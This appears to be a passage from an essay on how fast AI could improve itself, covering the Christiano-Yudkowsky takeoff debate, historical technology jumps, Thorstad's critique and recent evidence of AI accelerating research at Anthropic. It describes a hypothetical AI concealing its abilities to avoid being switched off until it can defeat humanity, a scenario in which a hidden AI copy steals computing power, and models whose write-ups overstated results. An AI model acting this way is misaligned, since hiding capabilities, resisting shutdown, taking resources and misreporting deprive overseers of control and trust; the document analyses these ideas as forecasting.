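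Seven million years is also only 1.4 percent of the roughly 500 million years that animals have been evolving bigger brains. The same fraction of AI's history, which began in the mid-1950s, is about one year. Astral Codex Ten admits that this comparison is forced, since nothing ties the pace of AI research to the pace of evolution.

Christiano replied that natural selection was not favoring the abilities in question. Being able to learn engineering would barely affect how many offspring a chimpanzee has, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better engineers may have been possible without being selected for. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to have a sales department. When it sets one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because of the earlier oversight. AI companies want their systems to be useful,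 so they have a strong reason to make any simple change that would help.

The research group AI Impacts considers the same argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI). It suggests that humans may owe much of their success to language and shared inventions, and less to individual cleverness. If so, part of the gap between apes and humans is a gap in accumulated knowledge, and AI systems that learn from human writing get much of that knowledge from the start.

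Yudkowsky answered that natural selection did not favor nuclear engineering in humans either. It favored chipping flint axes and outwitting other people, and the same brain was also good enough for nuclear engineering. He concluded that at least one small design change opens up many abilities at once. He saw no reason developers would first have to find a design that was 95 percent as general and had a tenth of the impact.

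*Continuing the takeoffs debate* later critiqued Christiano's reply. A commenter on it reduced the dispute to whether simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will keep making all the simple changes that would greatly improve their systems. If no simple changes could have helped chimpanzees this much, the transition to humans was sharp and Christiano's explanation fails. If such changes were possible and developers reliably make the equivalent ones, AI should improve gradually. If developers overlook some of them, AI could improve suddenly when somebody notices.

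A variant of the argument compares humans with each other. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of about normal size, but he was far better than most people at inventing technology. Christiano conceded that his reply is somewhat weaker here, because natural selection came closer to favoring technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

### Spare hardware and unread data

If software is the last thing missing, the necessary hardware may already exist when someone finds a good AI design. Searching for that design probably takes more computing power than training one system, and training takes more than running it. So whoever finds the design could run a huge number of copies at once, or train a larger version. Bostrom similarly argued that an AI trained on a small database could improve quickly by reading the whole Library of Congress.

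Suppose a new kind of AI could immediately use 100 times as much hardware as its predecessor. If the supply of hardware normally doubles every two years, that increase equals about 13 years of growth. But the AI gets this gain only once, and after that it has to wait for new chips like everyone else.

AI Impacts also doubts that so much hardware would be left over, because developers would already have added it if that were a cheap way to get a much better AI. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) responds to the library example that the library's contents already belong to humanity's collective knowledge, which "has only taken us so far." This doesn't fully answer the example, since no single person has read everything in the library, and a mind that had might notice connections that nobody else has. But language models have now read far more than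 any person could, including much of the public web, without becoming superintelligent. Developers have therefore already used much of this reserve.

It is less clear whether an AI could suddenly gain much more hardware. The leading companies already train their models on enormous numbers of chips, but they could also give a promising new system the chips they use to serve customers and run experiments. In one of Yudkowsky's 2021 scenarios, excited developers give an AI ten times as much computing time, and a hidden copy of it later steals more. A tenfold increase would matter most if the AI were just short of being able to improve itself without help.

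### Fast minds and many copies

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, expected computer hardware to keep improving at its usual rate even after superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky once asked him to imagine minds that think a million times as fast as humans. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and as much thinking as fits in the years between Socrates and Alan Turing in about 21 hours. Yudkowsky doubted that they would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of chips.

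Digital minds are also easy to copy. As a rule of thumb, training a language model on a word takes about three times as much computation as having it produce one. If a company trains a model on 15 trillion words in 100 days, the same chips could then produce up to 45 trillion words in the same time. If a human researcher produces 100,000 words of thoughts and notes a day, that would equal the output of 4.5 million researchers. The real number would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text, but training just one human researcher takes about twenty years.

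AI Impacts replies that all software is easy to copy. When a company releases a better audio player, millions of people can install it, but most already have one that is only slightly worse. Similarly, the first million copies of a human-level AI would probably replace a million copies of an AI slightly below human level. Copying can make an existing jump bigger, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

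Christiano made the same point about self-improvement. Before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and people will use that one too. He still expects runaway growth, but thinks it will build up through these intermediate stages.

This is a good reply to the claim that progress would be discontinuous, but not to the claim that it would be fast, because a smooth rise can still take only months.

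### One missing piece

Some inventions do almost nothing until the last part is in place, and Yudkowsky expects general intelligence to be more like these than like a bigger version of an existing program. An hour before the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, started its chain reaction, it nearly worked but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' unsuccessful prototypes did not fly at 80 percent of the speed of the successful one. Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody had launched a currency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and attracted a tenth of its transactions.

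Reducing Suffering's *AGI continues default trends* gives a reason to doubt a hard takeoff. Flight and nuclear weapons each depended on a few relatively simple physical principles, but an economy or a computer has many interacting components, so a breakthrough in one improves the whole only a little. For example, if an economy consists of 100 equal industries and one becomes ten times as large, total output rises by 9 percent.

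The components of an AI's performance may multiply rather than add up. If performance is the product of 100 factors and one of them rises from 0.01 to 1, performance rises 100-fold. An AI with an excellent memory, wide knowledge and no ability to notice its own mistakes might be useless for long research projects, then suddenly become very good at them once that was fixed. But multiplication also works against a takeoff, because once the worst factor is fixed, the next-worst one limits further progress, and the AI has to improve everything at once to keep accelerating.

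AI Impacts replies that the bigger the reward for finding the missing piece of AI, the earlier somebody will pay for a clumsy version of it. Suppose that guns were 100 times as useful if their bullets flew at just over 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost 100 times as much on making such a gun, and would probably build one while it was still very expensive. Value for money would not jump, even if bullet speed did. This argument works only if people can tell in advance where the threshold is. The gun makers in the example know, but AI developers may not know which ability is missing.

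Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in a later round of the debate, thought that nuclear weapons were a special case because they depended on entirely new physics. Even before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, the new physics was a reason to expect a jump, and he saw nothing comparable in AI.

Uneven skills could create a different kind of threshold. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough to replace human drivers, they may be far better than humans at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts points out that people usually benefit from such strengths earlier, by using the partial technology as a tool, as drivers already do with navigation software. But it concedes that this does not always work, since a human driver cannot make use of the quick reactions of a computer that drives dangerously.

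The same could happen in AI research. Suppose AI does 90 percent of a project 100 times as fast as people, but people still have to do the other 10 percent at their usual speed. The project goes about 9 times as fast as before. If the AI learns to do the last part just as quickly, the project suddenly goes 100 times as fast, even if the AI's other abilities stay the same. This seems to be one of the better arguments for a jump, although companies could make the jump smaller by gradually having people check the work less often.

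### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's main argument for a gradual takeoff is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. If the worse version is almost as valuable and many people are trying, somebody will probably make it first. An AI that could double the world economy in a year should therefore come after an AI that could double it in four years, and everyone will have had time to notice the earlier one.

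In 2021 Yudkowsky did not dispute that weaker AIs would come first, but he denied that their effects would be in proportion to their abilities. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about it. When its IQ goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Yet someone who later plotted the right measure would find a perfectly steady trend.

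Yudkowsky also expected laws and institutions to keep weaker AIs from having much effect. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait was for testing and approval, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. He thought the world might end before ordinary people could buy a self-driving car. In his main scenario, the economy keeps growing at about 5 percent a year until a superintelligence kills everyone, and Christiano's four-year doubling never happens.

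The AI might also hide what it can do. Suppose its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could defeat humanity. If it expects people to switch it off once they learn what it can do, its best plan is to appear harmless for a year. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could conceal only 95 percent of such a plan would have a reason not to start, while one that could conceal all of it would have a reason to go ahead. A small improvement in ability could completely change what the AI does.

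Christiano's argument is strongest where many competent people are looking for the same improvements. Yudkowsky accused him of assuming a world without "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's term for valuable discoveries that almost nobody else knows about. Christiano answered that secrets exist but are rare, especially in big industries, because making something valuable generally takes a lot of work and large rewards attract more people to do it. The Wright brothers had few competitors and little money at stake, while AI already had plenty of competitors and money in 2021 and has far more now. That makes it less likely that one small team will find a simple trick that everyone else has missed.

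Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction they disagreed on, but eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave an AI an 8 percent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. If these numbers fairly represent the two views, the result favors Yudkowsky's by about two to one. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's about 67 percent. However, the bet was about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, and progress can be surprisingly fast while still being smooth.

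### Jumps in the history of technology

People can at least count how often technology has jumped in the past. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, suppose a technology stood at 600 units and had been gaining two units a year, and somebody reached 800 units five years later. The gain of 200 units would equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Since it took only five years, the discontinuity is 95 years.

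In *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities, or sudden jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 were equal to at least a century of progress. Many of the discontinuities depended on poor data or on a doubtful choice of trend line. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that was clearly a break with the earlier trend. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one such break.

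Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in explosive energy per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable represented about 2,000 years in message speed. However, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular for recognising images, was not a jump of that size either.

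The group had deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 12 out of 38 is more like an upper limit than a typical rate. The kind of measure also mattered:

| What the trend measured | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of ships | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as the brightness of a lamp | 8 | 4 | 3 |
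| How well a product does its job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Jumps were common in single features but rare in measures closer to what people wanted. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smooth where people are trying hard to improve something. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought an enormous jump in power per kilogram, but not clearly in destruction per dollar. The third row has only six trends, however, which is too few to support a strong conclusion.

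AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year, or about a 1 percent chance per decade for any one trend. Its *Likelihood* page concludes that none of the arguments it reviewed gives a good reason to expect a much higher chance for AI, though it leaves the question open. The forecaster Nuño Sempere looked at 50 technologies without selecting them for jumps and judged that 12 had a big one. Shah suggested the right starting estimate for AI might be closer to 5 percent, partly because a jump near human level is a much more specific prediction than a jump at some point in a technology's history.

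Yudkowsky's side objected to using such base rates, arguing that someone who wants to know whether a nuclear bomb can destroy a city should study nuclear physics, not the history of the telescope. This would be reasonable if anyone had a theory of intelligence as good as nuclear physics, but nobody does. That makes the historical record more useful than it would otherwise be, though both sides can pick favorable examples from it. Yudkowsky chose the nuclear bomb, Bitcoin and apes, and Christiano chose chess programs, ships and the Industrial Revolution.

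The definition of a jump may also be too strict for this purpose. AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years, because ten years is not long in the history of bridges or ships. In a field that moves as fast as AI, a lead of three years might be enough to prevent anyone else from catching up. The investigation is good evidence against a century of AI progress arriving in one step, but a hard takeoff could happen without a jump that large.

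### Hall's circularity and Naam's chip company

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued in *Engineering Utopia* (2008) that many hard-takeoff stories are circular. In them, an AI at about human level redesigns its software, hardware and supply of resources by itself, faster than the rest of the world could, which would require it to be far superhuman already. Hall thought a young AI would do better to specialise in whatever it was best at and buy everything else.

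The objection is strong against a scenario in which one program in a basement has to compete with the combined research of the whole economy. It is weaker if the starting point is a large company with millions of AI researchers, because none of them has to be better than a good human and the company can already buy chips and electricity. The philosopher David Chalmers also allowed for a version of the argument that does not depend on general intelligence. It requires only some ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, and skill at AI design is the obvious candidate. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the gains from specialising and trading would spread to everyone else.

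Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, made a more concrete objection in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014). Intel had tens of thousands of intelligent people and vast numbers of processors working on better processors. It used each generation of chips to design the next, so it had been improving its own tools for decades. As a result, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, which is impressive but not a hard takeoff.

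Yudkowsky's answer to Kurzweil also applies to Naam. Intel's chips became millions of times as powerful, but the engineers who used them still thought at the same speed. If engineers' thinking takes half the time needed to develop a chip and computer calculations take the other half, infinitely fast computers would only double the speed of development. If AI replaced the engineers as well, human thinking would no longer slow the process.

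Naam's example does show that a feedback loop is not enough by itself for a hard takeoff. AI Impacts argues that such loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate everything around them. Intel's loop would also have slowed down without a growing supply of researchers. An automated AI company would not be slowed by human engineers as Intel was, but it would still have to wait for factories and experiments.

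### Slow people and slow materials

Max More, a philosopher and early advocate of using technology to enhance humans, argued that even a superintelligence would not change the world overnight. It would have to work with organisations that make decisions slowly, persuade people to cooperate, and move physical materials. A few human-level minds running very fast would spend most of their time waiting for everyone else.

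Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turned a similar idea into a model. An AI looks for improvements by testing hypotheses, and every test takes the same time however intelligent the AI is. Intelligence, β, is the probability that the AI picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, the chance that the next test succeeds is

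β + (1 − β)r

If half the hypotheses are useful, a superintelligence with β = 0.9 progresses only about 1.7 times as fast as an ordinary researcher with β = 0.1, because the researcher often succeeds by luck. If one hypothesis in 100 is useful, the superintelligence progresses about 8.3 times as fast. It can never progress more than 9 times as fast, the ratio between the two values of β, however rare useful hypotheses are.

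In Luuk's simulations, an AI that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to make every available discovery in a digital setting, and 902 in a physical setting where each test took 100 times as long. When ten of the steps in the digital setting needed official approval, the superintelligence's advantage over the ordinary researcher fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

The limit of 9 comes from the choice of 0.9 and 0.1. With a much worse baseline, the same formula allows an advantage of 1,000. In the model, intelligence also affects only which test comes next. A real superintelligence might run many tests at once, design a faster test, or use existing data to avoid a test. So the model supports the claim that physical experiments take time, but we can't use it to estimate how much time a superintelligence would need.

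Luuk accepts that these delays affect purely digital work much less. This limits More's argument as well, because most AI research is writing and running programs. An AI might therefore become superintelligent while the outside world looked much the same, and be delayed by the slow people and materials More describes only when it tried to use its abilities. Chips are an exception, because a shortage could slow the research itself.

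### Thorstad's case, premise by premise

Thorstad argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons to doubt it and argues that Chalmers and Bostrom have not overcome them.

In Bostrom's model, intelligence increases a thousandfold in under 18 months. The same increase would take almost 350 years at 2 percent growth a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Thorstad first argues that such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence, because fast growth often stops. For example, a famous 1960 model of world population fitted the past well but predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

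This is a fair objection to growth without limit, and Ord also concludes that such growth is harder to achieve than recent models suggested. But a hard takeoff requires much less growth. World population rose from 1.6 billion to 4 billion between 1900 and 1975 before its growth slowed, and an AI could far surpass humans before its own growth slowed.

Thorstad's next reason for doubting a hard takeoff is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Replacing human researchers with AI would not change this, since the easy discoveries would be gone whoever made them. His critics can accept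 all of this and still argue that the outcome depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder. Estimates for software disagree on whether it does.

He then points out that if nine tenths of a process can go faster and one tenth cannot, this bottleneck keeps the whole process from ever going more than ten times as fast. But a bottleneck of this size is a much stronger argument against a takeoff in hours than against one in months.

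Physical limits are the fourth reason to doubt a hard takeoff. The smallest parts of a modern transistor are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chip factories now cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepted that there must be limits but saw little reason to think they lie just above the human level. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the birth canal limits its size, so it would be surprising if nothing could be much better.

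Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. As the example of chess ratings showed, though, the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale used to measure it.

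#### Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers relied on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of AI is 10 percent better than the last, the 74th will be over 1,000 times as good as the first. But if the gains shrink by a tenth each time, from 10 percent to 9 percent to 8.1 percent and so on, the AI never gets beyond about 2.65 times its original level. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether returns stay proportional for dozens of generations.

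Chalmers' evidence was that small differences in ability between humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that intelligence is not the same as skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. These are good objections to using Turing as proof, but they leave the thesis undecided.

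Bostrom offered several reasons why recalcitrance might stay low, including better data, more hardware and a single clever insight. Thorstad considers some of them plausible but too small in effect, and others little more than restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen. Bostrom's most mathematical reason drew on the history of AI, which he supposed had been doubling in ability every 18 months with roughly constant research effort. If ability grows exponentially while effort stays the same, recalcitrance must be falling as fast as ability rises. If an AI then supplied its own research effort, its ability would grow hyperbolically.

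Thorstad points out that the effort was not constant, since keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Whether this undermines Bostrom's model depends on how ability scales with the number of transistors, which rose about three-million-fold in those 43 years. If ability is proportional to that number, 18 times the effort was adding three million times as much ability each year, so recalcitrance fell about 165,000-fold and the model still produces an explosion. If each doubling of transistors adds only a fixed amount of ability, 18 times the effort was adding the same amount as before, so recalcitrance rose 18-fold. The correction therefore matters only if Thorstad is right that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware capacity.

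*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reviews this kind of criticism from philosophers and concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that it is credible that self-improvement could quickly produce changes that matter for safety. That seems about right as an assessment of Thorstad's arguments. He shows that Chalmers and Bostrom did not establish that explosive growth would be sustained, but he does much less to rule out a year or two of very fast progress that ends above the human level.

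### What AI researchers think

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early poll of experts. The median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050. The median estimate of the chance that AI would greatly surpass humans was 10 percent within two years of its arrival and 75 percent within thirty. Most of these experts therefore expected something closer to a soft takeoff.

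A series of larger surveys asked machine-learning researchers how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. In the first survey, published in 2017, 12 percent of researchers answered "quite likely", 17 percent "likely", 21 percent gave it about even odds, 24 percent answered "unlikely" and 26 percent "quite unlikely".

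*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey. It had 2,778 participants, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), but only 299 answered this question. Their median answer was "41–60%", the same as in the first survey, where 232 people answered, and the second, where 386 did. On related questions, the median participant did not expect rapid acceleration soon after human-level AI but thought there was a substantial chance of it.

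The question assumed that AI was already doing nearly all research, and it allowed five years for progress to speed up. A researcher could answer "quite likely" and still expect a soft takeoff, so this result does not imply a 50 percent chance of a hard one.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities. They remained divided over how soon self-improvement might come, how risky it was and whether it could lead to an intelligence explosion. Interviews with 25 selected people can show what researchers disagree about, but not how common each opinion is. Estimates of risk can also depend heavily on who is asked. The median AI researcher in 2023 put the risk of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at 5 percent, while the audience at a Harvard event on the subject put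 it at about 50 percent.

### Speed, continuity and what has changed

The arguments from apes, missing pieces, slightly worse versions and the history of technology are mostly about whether progress would be continuous. Someone could agree with Christiano on all four and still expect a hard takeoff, if the smooth progress lasted only a few months. The arguments about copying, Intel and slow materials, and most of Thorstad's reasons, are about how fast progress would be. Spare hardware matters to both questions, because it could cause a jump and then let many more AIs continue the work. Hall's objection is about whether one AI could start the process alone.

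AI progress has weakened several arguments for a jump. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as general in a strangely shallow way, and thought something deeper might arrive before AI had much practical effect. Since then, language models have become useful for programming, mathematics and research over many generations, each somewhat better than the last. Christiano would have predicted this gradual improvement, which makes it less likely that one algorithm separates useless AI from superintelligence. There could still be a late threshold, such as the point where AI no longer needs human help with research.

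Some sceptical arguments have also become weaker. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi wrote that no AI had ever sustained its own improvement and that humans had devised every major advance in AI design. AI has since taken over a growing share of the work at the leading AI companies, which makes the claim that people control every step much weaker, even if AI does not yet sustain its own improvement. This also undermines Hall's charge of circularity, because AI turned out to be useful for improving AI well before it was superhuman at everything.

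El Louadi also observed that annual gains on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But gains on any such test have to shrink as scores approach 100 percent. The smooth relationship he found between computing power and performance is better evidence against sudden jumps, but it leaves fast progress possible.

Christiano's economic prediction remains untested. AI has improved enormously since 2018, but the world economy still grows at roughly its old rate, far below the 19 percent a year needed to double in four years. A four-year doubling could still come before any one-year doubling, as he predicted. But if AI keeps improving this quickly while the economy barely responds, Yudkowsky's claim that slow institutions would keep the approach of superintelligence from showing up in growth statistics will look more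 plausible than it did in 2021.

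## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI companies now use their own models to build the next ones, so researchers can study the feedback loop directly instead of relying on analogies to apes and nuclear reactors. To tell a hard takeoff from a soft one, we would want to know how much faster AI improves because AI helps with the research, and how much of that research AI can do without people, since waiting for people limits the speedup. Most of all, we would want to know whether each gain makes the next one easier. A company that permanently doubles its pace makes ten years of progress in five, which is still a soft takeoff. If the pace keeps doubling, and each doubling comes sooner than the last, the same progress could take months.

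### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders can't learn much of this from public releases, because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. The most detailed evidence so far comes from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data between August and October 2026. Its staff studied test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, hiring and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

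METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence too, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

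The 1.9 estimate is less precise than its confidence interval suggests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks varies, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would make its later progress look too fast. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

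The acceleration could also have been a single jump. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, suggested that the model might have had an unusually large training run. If so, later models would return to a slower pace. However, METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and its data on the newer, unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely.

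A change in training methods is another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* shows faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. The first reasoning models came out in 2024, before AI could do much research, so progress can speed up without a feedback loop. But METR's baseline runs to October 2025 and already includes about a year of these models, so they probably don't explain all of the later acceleration.

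Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. In return for giving METR access, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the public still has to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

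That judgment is somewhat more credible because METR took no payment and, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But METR needs the goodwill of AI companies to get this kind of access again, a problem that METR itself raised, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

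Secrecy also delays public knowledge of how much AI is speeding up research. In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version said the factor was plausibly above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* recounts that, shortly before METR's reports came out, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. A three-month delay matters little in a soft takeoff, but a hard takeoff could be mostly over in that time.

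### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one, other causes would have sped it up by about 18 percent. The 80 percent is a judgment, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the figure. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

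METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but researchers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers twice as productive and nothing else changes, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.5, times as fast. But the researchers can now test twice as many ideas, so the company has a good reason to give them twice as much compute. If it does, progress becomes twice as fast, and AI gets 55 percent of the credit. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent to AI and 36 percent to the additional compute.

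One of METR's interviews, which Brinsa describes, supports this account. A researcher said that some ideas used to go untested because coding each one could take a day or two, and that AI now lets people try far more of them. One could still credit AI with the full 80 percent, since the company would have had less use for the compute without AI. Tadepalli's split also assumes that Anthropic could easily get more compute for research. If it had to take chips from customers or large training runs, it probably added less research compute, and AI's own share would be higher.

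The split between gains from AI and gains from more compute matters for takeoff because a company can copy software in seconds but has to wait for chips. If the pace of research doubled partly because researchers got twice as much compute, AI would speed it up less in a company that could not get more chips.

Estimates of individual productivity gains are much larger than METR's doubling. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing, and counting a missing answer as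 a "no".

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase still implies coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

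| Measure at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Employees' own estimates of their productivity | 12-fold |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8-fold |
| Kwa's estimate of a researcher's output | more than 2-fold |
| Pace at which test scores rise | 1.9-fold |
| The same pace, with other companies' models included | 1.4-fold |

Greenblatt's model can explain part of the gap between the first row and the fourth. With compute fixed, researchers who were really 12 times as productive would make progress 3.9 times as fast. That is still twice METR's estimate, so the employees are probably overestimating their gains, or something besides compute is slowing them down. To double the pace through labor alone, researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive.

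### How much AI can do without people

Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work, so leading a task did not mean doing it alone. Naam, the critic who used Intel as his example in 2014, pointed out in a September 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion that in Anthropic's graph of Claude's role, AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of research tasks and completed none of them autonomously.

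Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

OpenAI has published data on how often its models finish internal research tasks with and without help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human intervention 86 percent of the time. Naam reports that over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks the models could complete 80 percent of the time were roughly 15 minutes long, and that July was no better than the average.

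Small failure rates add up over a long project. If a five-hour project had twenty 15-minute steps, and an AI got each one right 86 percent of the time, it would get through all twenty without help only about 5 percent of the time. The real figure should be higher, because an AI can sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. But a research project that takes a person months has thousands of such steps, so an AI working alone would have to correct nearly all of its mistakes.

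In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested originality more directly by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

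This is evidence that AI could not yet replace the people who come up with new methods. But it comes from a single task, and Epoch compared the models with a human idea that had already worked. Most human ideas fail, so a typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen far short.

### Why tests and workplaces disagree

Standard tests suggest that AI can work alone for much longer than it used to. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the AI completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

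That rate is a tenfold increase every year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found about the same rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but by November it had not. If the trend continued, AI would be able to do tasks that take people a working month (160 hours) about nine months later, and tasks that take a working year about 22 months later.

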